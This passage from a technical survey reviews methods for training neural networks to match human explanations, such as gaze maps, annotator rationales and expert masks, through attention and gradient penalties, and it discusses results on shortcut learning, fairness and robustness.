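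A small penalty can greatly improve the match. In the hate speech experiments, a weight of 0.05 raised word-by-word agreement with annotators (measured by F1 score) from 0.12 to 0.54. A weight of 100, two thousand times larger, raised it only to 0.68.

### Inputs without a human map

Few datasets have a human map for every input. The simplest solution is to apply the penalty only to inputs that have one and train on the task alone for the rest. Eilertsen and colleagues did this, since annotators had marked words only in offensive or hateful posts. A uniform target for normal posts would have been a poor substitute, because it would train the model to attend equally to every word, even though some may matter more than others.

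As a side effect of their choice, the trained head put 99 per cent of its weight on a slur in one normal test post that used the word in a friendly way. The model correctly classified the post as normal, but the attention map marks the word an annotator would probably have marked if the post had been abusive, so it does not explain the classification.

A second solution is to predict the missing maps. Pani and Yang used an existing gaze predictor to produce maps for videos without eye tracking. The task was to anticipate which object a person would use next. With the predicted maps, the precision score rose from 22.1 to 25.0 for naming the object, and from 11.3 to 13.5 for naming both the object and the action. But the predicted maps contain the predictor's errors.

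### Punishing only what the model misses

A fixation is some evidence that a region matters. The absence of one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because people remember what they have just seen and notice things at the edge of their vision. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed a *coverage-based gaze loss*, intended to penalize a network for missing regions that people looked at but not for using others.

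Saran and colleagues used imitation learning to train networks to play Atari games from recordings of people playing. The networks were convolutional, an older design that applies small filters across the image and has no attention weights. Saran and colleagues therefore combined the activations of the last convolutional layer into a single map, applied a softmax, and used KL(human, model) as the penalty. The human gaze maps came from a predictor trained on real gaze recordings.

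The penalty is less one-sided than they describe. They argue that regions without fixations do not affect the loss, which is true of the terms in the sum, but the gradient $\alpha_k - h_k$ pushes those regions down anyway. In fact, no distance between two maps that each sum to one can count only the misses, because whatever the model lacks in one place it has too much of in another. A one-sided penalty needs a point at which it stops, for example

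$$\max\Big(0,\; 0.6 - \sum_{i \in R}\alpha_i\Big)$$

where $R$ is the set of parts that people looked at. Once those parts hold 60 per cent of the weight, the penalty is zero, and the task alone determines where the other 40 per cent goes.

The gaze penalty improved the networks' play in most games. With 15 minutes of recorded play, a network that copied people's actions scored higher with the penalty in 19 of 20 games, by 95 per cent on average. A method that has to infer the actions from the screen improved in 14 games, and one that first infers what the player is trying to achieve improved in 15. The average gains for these two methods were larger, at up to 390 per cent, but a few games with low starting scores can inflate such averages, so the number of games improved is a better guide. Saran and colleagues tried seven to nine penalty weights for each method and list the need for this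 tuning as a limitation.

Saran and colleagues ran two further experiments on why gaze helped. When they replaced the gaze maps with maps of movement on the screen, the method that infers actions still improved, but by less on average. They also printed the player's previous action on the screen, which lets a network repeat that action instead of learning when to change it. The gaze penalty reduced the dependence on this shortcut but did not remove it, as scores fell by 34 per cent with the penalty and by 48 per cent without it.

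Research on text also supports leniency towards extra regions. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, gave a trained BERT model only the sentences that annotators had marked in a reading comprehension test. Its accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on the full texts. This advantage disappeared when they removed about 40 per cent of the marked words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On two other datasets, the model needed more than 90 per cent of the marked words to benefit.

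Some rationales are also poor training targets. In the same reading test, 26 per cent of the rationales led the model to a wrong answer, and it would have answered about a quarter of those questions correctly from the full text. Carton and colleagues therefore tried ignoring unhelpful rationales in training and giving more importance to finding all the marked words. They trained one network to select words and another to answer from the selection, rather than penalising attention weights. Accuracy rose by 3 per cent on the reading test but only 0.4 per cent on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human explanations.

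### Whether marked words help on new data

Early attempts to learn from explanations were mostly disappointing, and Carton and colleagues wrote that improvements in accuracy had "proven elusive". Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, suggested that one reason may be that a large language model already has the information in the explanation or can infer it. They had their model retrieve explanations of earlier examples and process them together with the new input, rather than training its attention. This raised accuracy from below 65 per cent to above 95 on an artificial task they had designed for the purpose, but brought no improvement on three existing datasets, including e-SNLI.

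Tests on held-out examples from the training dataset can also miss the most important benefit, since shortcuts still work there. *ER-Test* (2022) describes earlier tests under a distribution shift as few and narrow, and proposes three kinds of test. The first uses datasets the model wasn't trained on. The second uses contrast sets, in which small edits to an example usually change the right answer. The third kind, functional tests, checks one specific ability at a time.

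Stacey and colleagues had already run a fairly broad test of the first kind. They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence is about a wet brown dog swimming and the second is about a dog sleeping in his bed. An annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the target map puts a quarter of the weight each on "dog" and "swims" in the first sentence and "dog" and "sleeping" in the second. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 25 training runs. It includes a control in which they shuffled the target weights within each sentence.

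| Test set | No penalty | Human markings | Shuffled markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, held-out pairs from the same dataset | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard, pairs that need both sentences | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI, texts from other sources | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS, pairs on which common shortcuts fail | 56.8 | 58.4 | not given |
| ANLI, pairs written to be difficult | 31.8 | 31.4 | not given |

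The gains are small but consistent on the first three test sets. Shuffled markings made the model worse than no penalty, so the content of the markings matters. The gain on HANS is the largest, but it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and 58 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On ANLI, which has three possible answers, neither model did better than guessing.

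A plausible explanation for the improvement is that the model relied less on a well-known shortcut in sentence-pair datasets: the second sentence alone often gives away the answer, because of how annotators wrote it. Without attention training, the summary token gave only 23 per cent of its attention weight to the first sentence and the marker that ends it. With training on all 12 heads, this share was 51 per cent. In the layer below, which had no penalty of its own, the first sentence's share rose from 31 to 54 per cent. The model also improved more on SNLI-hard than on the ordinary test set. SNLI-hard consists of pairs that a model using only the second sentence got wrong.

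With DeBERTa, a more accurate successor to BERT, the gain on SNLI shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. This is partly because fewer errors remained to correct, and it also fits Hase and Bansal's suggestion that better models have less to learn from explanations.

### Supervised Rational Attention

*Supervised Rational Attention* (SRA), by Eilertsen and colleagues, applies a squared-error loss to one attention head. Its main dataset, HateXplain, contains 20,148 social media posts labelled normal, offensive or hateful. A word counts as marked if at least half of the annotators who marked anything in the post chose it. The table compares SRA with published results for plain BERT and for an earlier attention penalty from the HateXplain paper.

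| Measure | Plain BERT | Earlier penalty | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| Posts where the highlighted words overlap well with the marked ones (F1) | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.539 |
| Agreement word by word (F1) | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.651 |
| Ranking marked words above others | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 | −0.013 |
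| Fairness: separating toxic from normal posts that mention an identity group | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
| Fairness: avoiding false alarms on normal posts that mention a group | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| Fairness: catching toxic posts that mention a group | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.835 |

Accuracy hardly changed. SRA's attention maps became far more plausible by the two F1 scores, but not by how well attention ranks the marked words above the others. The F1 scores require a cut-off between highlighted and other words, which probably works better with SRA because it concentrates attention on a few words.

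Faithfulness did not improve in the same way. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the model's confidence falls when the high-attention words are removed, and it should be high if the model depends on them. It was slightly lower for SRA than for plain BERT. *Sufficiency* measures how much confidence falls when only those words remain. It was slightly negative for SRA, so the model was a little more confident with those words alone than with the full text. The model can answer from the high-attention words, but it can also find much of its evidence elsewhere.

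The comparison is clearer on a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 posts, which was also used to test LIME, an attribution method that removes words and observes the effect. SRA's attention maps agreed better with the annotators' highlighted words than LIME did on a standard version of the same language model. But removing the words SRA highlighted had about half the effect of removing LIME's, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.45 and 0.91.

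Training on the marked words had almost no effect on fairness in English. In the same series of experiments, Eilertsen and colleagues' model scored 0.717, 0.717 and 0.817 on three fairness measures without the penalty, and 0.712, 0.721 and 0.819 with it. The results seem mixed when compared with published baselines, with a large improvement in catching toxic posts about identity groups and a decline in separating toxic from normal ones, but those baselines came from a different training setup. In Portuguese, the first fairness score fell from 0.92 with a very small penalty weight to 0.87 with a weight of 20.

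One post in the test data compares refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Without the penalty, the model spread its attention over neutral words and gave hate speech a probability of 7 per cent. SRA moved the attention to the comparison and raised the probability to 39 per cent, but the model still classified the post as offensive rather than as hate speech.

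Eilertsen and colleagues also suspected that many of the model's apparent errors were due to wrong labels. Two reviewers examined the 597 test posts the model had misclassified and judged 335 of the labels doubtful. Accuracy was 0.814 without those 335 posts, but removing only misclassified posts is bound to raise the score.

SRA's tests used held-out posts from the same datasets, with a separate model for each language. They did not include a distribution shift, so they cannot show whether the model became more reliable.

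### Vision transformers and human fixations

Knights applied the method to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 10,000 training images with mouse-movement maps from SALICON. Knights combined the attention of all layers with *attention rollout*, which averages the heads in each layer, adds a term for the information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results from the first layer to the last. The product estimates how much each image patch contributes to the summary token. Training changed only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the model's parameters.

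Knights penalised changes in the summary token's final vector instead of using a task loss. The classifier, which Knights kept fixed, computes the model's answer from this vector, so training discouraged any change in the answers, including improvements.

The maps moved towards the human ones on every validation image and by all five measures of agreement. They also matched the human maps better than those of a shuffled control, which Knights trained on maps from other images. The model's preference for large objects became a slight preference for small ones, as in people. Its preference for people and animals over inanimate objects grew from 0.021 to 0.029, on a scale where the human value was 0.077. But the shuffled control reached 0.025, so about half of that change did not depend on pairing each image with its own map. Attention also became more concentrated, but this closed only about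 a tenth of the gap with the human maps.

Accuracy stayed statistically equal. Knights tested this with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit equal accuracy than a difference in accuracy. The factor was 222 for ImageNet, the standard set of photographs, 243 for ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as fog, snow and noise, and 89 for ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Knights presents this as human-like attention without a loss of accuracy. It is also evidence that human-like attention did not make the model more robust, because accuracy did not rise on the distorted images or on ObjectNet.

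The same approach failed with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent, and the correlation between its maps and human ones, which the penalty was meant to raise, fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that training can adjust a transformer's separate attention weights without damaging what the network has learned, whereas a convolutional network has no such weights. But the two experiments also differed in the attribution method, the penalty weight, the learning rate and the layers that training could change. Saran and colleagues' convolutional networks did not fail in this way, so the design alone may not be the cause.

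### Gaze in vision-language models

Pani and Yang tested the method on a task where gaze should be especially informative about the next action, because people usually look at an object just before reaching for it. They trained five vision-language models on about 33 hours of head-mounted camera video, with recorded gaze, from 80 people in the Ego4D dataset. The models learned to describe either what the camera wearer was doing or what the wearer would do in the next two seconds.

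The penalty applied to a new attention block between the image encoder and the language model. The human maps combined gaze from the previous 200 milliseconds, shifted to follow movement in the picture, and left out gaze from moments when the view was too different. After training, 68 per cent of the ten most attended patches fell within the area of human gaze, up from 42 per cent before.

The descriptions also improved. Pani and Yang scored how closely their meaning matched reference descriptions written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In all five models, scores rose by 0.09 to 0.10 for predicting the next action and by 0.05 to 0.07 for describing the current one. In a blind check of 200 descriptions, invented objects or actions appeared in 28 with the gaze penalty and 41 without it, though a difference of that size could be partly due to chance.

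They ran several controls on OpenFlamingo, the model with the best scores. The table gives its scores for predicting the next action.

| Version of OpenFlamingo | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.653 |
| New attention block, penalty weight of zero | 0.632 |
| Extra attention layers, no gaze | 0.670 |
| Gaze drawn onto the training images | 0.687 |
| Gaze coordinates given as text | 0.702 |
| Penalty with one gaze point per frame | 0.651 |
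| Penalty with combined gaze | 0.751 |

The extra layers explain little of the gain, and the penalty works better than gaze as an input. Single gaze points failed, perhaps partly because some of them fall in the middle of an eye movement, where they mark nothing in particular. The order of the arguments in the KL divergence may have contributed to the failure, because KL(model, human) heavily penalises any attention weight outside a small blob.

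The controls do not include gaze maps from other videos or a fixed blob in the middle of the frame. People tend to turn their heads towards what they are working on, so a model could improve just by learning to focus on the centre. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing where each person looked.

Pani and Yang also tested the models on EGTEA Gaze+, another set of first-person videos, without further training. The gains for predicting the next action were 0.05 to 0.09, slightly smaller than on Ego4D. This is better evidence of reliability than a test on the original dataset, but the change in data was mild, because the base version of OpenFlamingo scored 0.650 on the new videos, almost the same as before.

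Gaze data can also serve as a model's input. GazeReward, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, adds gaze data to the input of a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a language model's answers. The gaze data provides further evidence of people's preferences, but training does not penalize attention weights that differ from a human map.

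## Training a model's sensitivity to match human judgements

A model can still rely on a shortcut when its attention weights match human judgements, so constraining how its output responds to the input is more direct. If a radiologist has marked the heart as the relevant part of an X-ray, changes to the shoulder should not change the diagnosis, and a penalty during training can make the diagnosis less sensitive to them. This works with most neural networks, with or without attention weights.

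### Right for the Right Reasons

The original penalty of this kind uses the input gradient. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from a mask $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. They then train the network to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\ln \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \ln\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

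The first term is the ordinary task loss, in which $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's probability for class $k$. The second term squares the gradient of the log probabilities wherever the mask is 1. The third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small, a standard precaution against overfitting.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarge those on relevant ones, because even relevant features can have small gradients and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The mask need not cover every example, since an example without marks adds nothing to the second term.

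With two classes, the second term has an odd property. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $z$ the difference between the two *logits*, the network's raw scores before the softmax. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\ln p + \ln(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

The penalty is therefore strongest where the network is confident and vanishes at $p = 0.5$, so a shortcut can still tip close cases.

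Ross and colleagues tested whether the penalty could change what a network learns. They made images of 5 by 5 pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and the other about three pixels in the top row. Networks trained normally always used the corners. With a penalty on the corners, the network learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5 per cent of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

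A harder test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy on test images was 55 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalising the gradient on the squares restored accuracy to its normal level. But Ross and colleagues had added the squares themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark.

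They also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows the shortcut. After training one network, they marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trained another, which had to classify the images using other features. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, but some later networks used the squares again. The method produces several accurate networks, and an expert still has to decide which of them uses the right features.

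### GradMask and ActDiff

*GradMask*, by Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), adapts the idea to medical images in which an expert has outlined the diseased area. Let $m$ be 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ be the logits for "diseased" and "healthy". The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1 - \hat y_0|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\right\rVert_2$$

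where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A simpler version penalises the gradient of $\hat y_1$ alone. Simpson and colleagues preferred the difference, because a feature that raises both logits equally does not change the diagnosis. This gradient also lacks the factor $1-2p$, so the penalty still applies when the network is undecided.

Simpson and colleagues trained networks on only 64 or 128 images, few enough to make overfitting a serious problem, and averaged the results over 20 runs. AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. These tests included no distribution shift, so the results mostly concern overfitting in small datasets.

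Viviano and colleagues proposed *ActDiff*, which does not use gradients. It compares the network's internal response to an image with its response to a version in which the pixels outside the marked region are in random order:

$$\tilde x = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot \text{shuffle}(x), \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(\tilde x) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $o$ is the vector of values in a layer near the end of the network. Shuffling destroys the shapes outside the marked region but keeps the same range of brightness, whereas blacking out the region would add an artificial edge that the network could learn to recognise.

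A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a gradient penalty can miss the effect of a large one. Suppose a marker is either absent from a training image ($s=0$) or present ($s=1$), and the output depends on it as $3s^2-2s^3$. The slope, $6s-6s^2$, is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is also zero, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 when the marker appears. ActDiff can detect this jump because it compares two quite different images.

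Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for a standard family of smooth functions. Zero gradients at the training points keep the output from changing elsewhere only if the function is very smooth overall, and that much smoothing can reduce accuracy. They therefore train the network to give the right answer even when the irrelevant features change in the most harmful way within some limit $\kappa$:

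$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot A),\, y\big)$$

The most harmful change is hard to find when there are many irrelevant features. In an example from Heo and colleagues, $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. If training uses random changes instead of the most harmful one, the irrelevant features receive a total weight of $D/(D+K)$. For $K=10$, this is 9 per cent with one irrelevant feature and 91 per cent with a hundred. Combining such perturbations with a gradient penalty worked best in their experiments and cut the error rate of the best earlier method by 20 to 90 per cent.

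### A linear example

The effect of a gradient penalty is easy to see in a model with two features, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Let $x_1$ be the size of the heart on an X-ray and $x_2$ a marker that shows which hospital took the X-ray. In the training data, both features equal the label $y$, which is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones.

Any weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. Because the features are identical, gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally at every step and ends at (0.5, 0.5). At a new hospital where the marker is reversed, $x_2=-y$ and the output is $0.5y - 0.5y = 0$, which favors neither label.

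The gradient of the output with respect to the marker is just $w_2$. With squared error as the task loss, the model now has to minimise

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + \lambda w_2^2$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the only minimum is at (1, 0). The output is then $y$ at both hospitals, the right answer.

The penalty costs nothing here because heart size predicts the disease perfectly. If $x_1$ is instead $y$ plus noise with variance 1, the average loss becomes $(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + \lambda w_2^2$, and the size of the penalty weight matters:

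| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Average squared error, same hospital | Average squared error, marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| 9 | (0.47, 0.05) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Very large | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, the model uses only the marker and is wrong about every patient at the new hospital. A stronger penalty improves its predictions there but worsens them for patients from the original hospital. Anyone who chose $\lambda$ by testing on more of the original hospital's patients would therefore set it to zero.

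### Shortcuts inside the marked region

All these methods assume the shortcut is outside the region people marked. If the mask includes both features in the linear example as relevant, the penalty does nothing and the weights stay at (0.5, 0.5).

A shortcut that is partly inside the region causes a similar problem. We can add a third feature to the example, so that one trace of the hospital is inside the marked region and another is outside. All three features equal the label in training. Ordinary training gives each a weight of one third, and the output at the new hospital is $-y/3$, which is wrong. A penalty on the outside trace changes the weights to 0.5 for heart size, 0.5 for the inside trace and 0 for the outside trace. The model has partly replaced the outside trace with the inside one, and its output at the new hospital is zero. This may be common in X-rays, where Zech and colleagues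 found that most regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used photographs of the retina to test the effect of a shortcut's position. Their system grades diabetic eye disease using only the responses of lesion detectors within the retina, which is a stricter rule than a penalty. They added an artificial marker that was correlated with severe disease in training, then reversed the correlation. The table shows how much the reversal reduced agreement with the true grades on two datasets, APTOS and DDR. Agreement is 1 for perfect grading and 0 for chance.

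| Position of the marker | Ordinary network (APTOS, DDR) | Lesion-based system (APTOS, DDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the retina | 0.192, 0.157 | 0.000, 0.001 |
| Inside the retina | 0.179, 0.167 | 0.262, 0.199 |

The restriction removed almost all of the outside marker's influence but gave no protection against the inside marker. It also depended on an accurate mask. An earlier mask identified the retina by brightness and counted 70 per cent of the added bright marker's area as retina. With that mask, the same trained systems lost 0.245 and 0.333 when the outside marker was reversed.

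### Tests on crosses and X-rays

Viviano and colleagues compared Right for the Right Reasons, GradMask and ActDiff on the same data. They included an adversarial variant of ActDiff, in which a second network is trained to distinguish shuffled images from originals using the first network's internal responses, while the first is trained to prevent this. As a simple control, they trained a network only on the shuffled images. They averaged every result over ten training runs with different random seeds.

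The first dataset had 500 artificial training images. The network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two, but it could also get the answer from a small box, which was in the bottom left corner for one cross and the bottom right for two. The test images reversed these positions. Ordinary training produced an AUC of 0, so the network had learned only the box. ActDiff, its adversarial variant and the control all solved the task. Right for the Right Reasons and GradMask stopped the network from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best scores. On this dataset, networks whose attribution maps matched the crosses better also tended to classify better.

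In the second dataset, described earlier, the source of an X-ray was a shortcut for detecting an enlarged heart. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The third dataset contained 2,696 training images for detecting pneumonia, with boxes that experts had drawn around the affected areas. The shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. One view accounted for 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other view for 90 per cent of those in the test set.

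Viviano and colleagues scored each attribution map by selecting the pixels with the highest attribution, taking the same number of pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by these pixels and the mask by the total area the two covered together. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the scores for input gradients and the AUC with and without the shortcut in the data.

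| Method | Source: AUC with shortcut | Source: map match | Source: AUC without shortcut | View: AUC with shortcut | View: map match | View: AUC without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial variant | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
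| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

With the view shortcut, ordinary training was much worse than guessing, because the network kept using the view after the pattern had reversed. ActDiff had the highest AUC, 0.68, but its maps stayed far from the experts' boxes. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing, so choosing between the two by their maps would have meant picking the worse network.

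With the source shortcut, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC. But the control trained only on shuffled images had the highest AUC, even though its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt whether attribution maps could show that a network had learned a shortcut.

They suggest one reason why an accurate model's maps can fail to match the marked regions. A filter that a convolutional network learned inside the marked region can also respond to similar patterns outside it, so the map will mark places outside the region even if the network has learned useful features.

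The comparison is less fair to Right for the Right Reasons than it looks. Penalty weights from 0.0001 to 10 were tested, and the lowest was selected for this method on both X-ray datasets with a shortcut. The penalty was so close to being switched off that this would explain why the results with the view shortcut are nearly identical to those of ordinary training. Ross and colleagues had mostly used a weight of 1,000, though the two studies may have scaled the loss differently.

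ActDiff's large gain is also open to question. Because ActDiff did badly on data without a shortcut, Viviano and colleagues repeated their search with much smaller penalty weights. This restored the AUC for an enlarged heart to 0.93, but the AUC for pneumonia rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, far below the 0.76 from ordinary training. With the view shortcut, the selected weight was about $10^{-12}$ and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before.

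Something other than the ActDiff penalty may have caused much of the gain, because a penalty multiplied by a trillionth should hardly affect training. Possible causes include the learning rate, which was hundreds of times lower than in ordinary training, and a side effect of running the shuffled images through the network. Viviano and colleagues suspect instead that ActDiff is powerful even at tiny weights when the marked area is small.

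Viviano and colleagues also acknowledge that the datasets were small, the shifts were large, and all the real images were medical. They call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that good maps and good generalisation are unrelated.

### The neural harmonizer

Right for the Right Reasons and GradMask only reduce sensitivity outside the marked region. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, also train the network to be most sensitive to the parts that people consider most important, using maps from the ClickMe game as the human data.

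They first compared these maps with the input gradients of 84 existing networks. They measured each match by rank correlation and divided it by the human ceiling of 0.66, which was the correlation between two halves of the players. The best match, DenseNet121, reached 38 per cent of this ceiling. The match got worse among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent on ImageNet, reached 22 per cent of the ceiling, the same as a network that was 63 per cent accurate. People tended to pick the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

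A simple baseline, the average of all ClickMe maps, matched individual maps better than half of the networks did. This average mostly marks the middle of the image.

Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off in 200 images from Clicktionary, an earlier game with two human players, and in a third experiment with 199 people. In the third experiment, participants saw an image for 0.4 seconds, with only some of its most important pixels visible, and said whether it showed an animal. When more pixels were visible, the accuracy of the better networks increased less like people's accuracy did.

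To improve the match, Fel and colleagues developed the *neural harmonizer*, which adds a penalty to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\lVert \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(h))\big)^+\Big\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is the map of input gradients, $h$ is the human map, and the last term again keeps the parameters small. The penalty compares the maps after three operations:

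- $P_i$ is level $i$ of a *Gaussian pyramid*, a stack of increasingly blurred and shrunken copies of the map. If the network is sensitive to a spot just beside the one people chose, the maps differ at the finest level but agree at the coarser ones.
- $z$ standardises each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gradients can be thousands of times larger in one network than in another, and this removes the difference in scale.
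- The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only the parts with above-average importance count.

Suppose a network has gradients of (2, 4, 6, 8) on the four patches of the earlier human map, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). Standardising gives (1.53, 0.22, −0.65, −1.09) for the human map and (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) for the gradients. Setting the negative values to zero leaves (1.53, 0.22, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.45, 1.34), and the distance between them is 2.09. Gradients of (2000, 4000, 6000, 8000) would give the same result.

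The last two operations also mean that a shortcut whose pixels have a below-average but still substantial gradient does not directly add to the penalty, whereas Right for the Right Reasons would penalise it.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet and applied the penalty to the images that had a ClickMe map. The vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4 per cent. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved similarly. EfficientNetB0, a compact convolutional network, matched people much better than before but was hardly more accurate. The harmonized networks also gave more human-like answers in the animal experiment, although they were not trained to do so.

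The gain in accuracy is most convincing for VGG16 and ResNet50, because Fel and colleagues confirmed that the same training recipe without the penalty gave those networks their usual accuracy. They report no such check for the transformer, so part of its 4 per cent gain may come from the recipe rather than the penalty. ImageNet's validation images resemble its training images, so shortcuts learned in training can still work on them. Fel and colleagues suspect that recent networks owe some of their accuracy to such shortcuts.

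### Human-like networks and adversarial inputs

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the survey to hundreds of networks and found that the trade-off begins only above a certain accuracy. Up to that point, more accurate networks matched the ClickMe maps more closely. The closest match came from a ResNet50 that explained about half of the variation in the human maps, and the match dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The networks' predictions of neural activity in monkeys' visual cortex improved and then worsened in a similar way.

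The ResNet50 at the peak was developed with *adversarial training*, in which a network is trained on images with tiny changes, usually invisible to people, that are designed to make it fail. It had not learned from human maps. Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reports a related link between human-like explanations and networks whose output can never change faster than their input. It makes sense that such networks have clearer maps, because they cannot be extremely sensitive to a few scattered pixels.

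The training objective can have a similar effect. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design both to classify images and to model which images are likely, varying the weight on each goal. The networks matched ClickMe maps best when the modelling goal had a weight of 30 per cent, again without any human maps in training. A human-like map therefore does not show that a network was trained on human data of this kind.

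Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks predict the neurons' activity better and that the networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes is more like humans'. The researchers aim to understand biological vision, so a human-like network is useful to them in itself. They accept that less human-like strategies may be valuable elsewhere, such as in analysing medical images.

If people resist adversarial changes, human-like networks might resist them too. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 vision models. They attacked each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at three strengths. They compared its accuracy under attack with its scores on 106 benchmarks, which measure similarity to brain recordings and to people's answers, as well as performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images.

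The average scores were weak predictors of accuracy under attack. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variation. Similarity to people's answers explained 7 per cent under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the others. Average performance on the other tasks explained up to 27 per cent. Some individual benchmarks predicted accuracy much better, especially those that test how a model responds to textures or whether it recognises objects by shape rather than texture. Many benchmarks based on people's answers were negatively correlated with accuracy under the stronger attacks.

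These are correlations among existing models, so they cannot show what training on human maps would do. But they give little reason to expect that making a model more human-like in general will make it more secure. Chang Ortega and colleagues add that a human-like model can reproduce human errors and biases.

### When a sensitivity penalty can be expected to help

Penalizing sensitivity helps most when the training data contain a shortcut that will fail later. On Viviano and colleagues' X-rays without a shortcut, no method beat ordinary training by more than 0.01, and several did considerably worse. Fel and colleagues' gains on ImageNet are an exception, but their training used almost 200,000 human maps.

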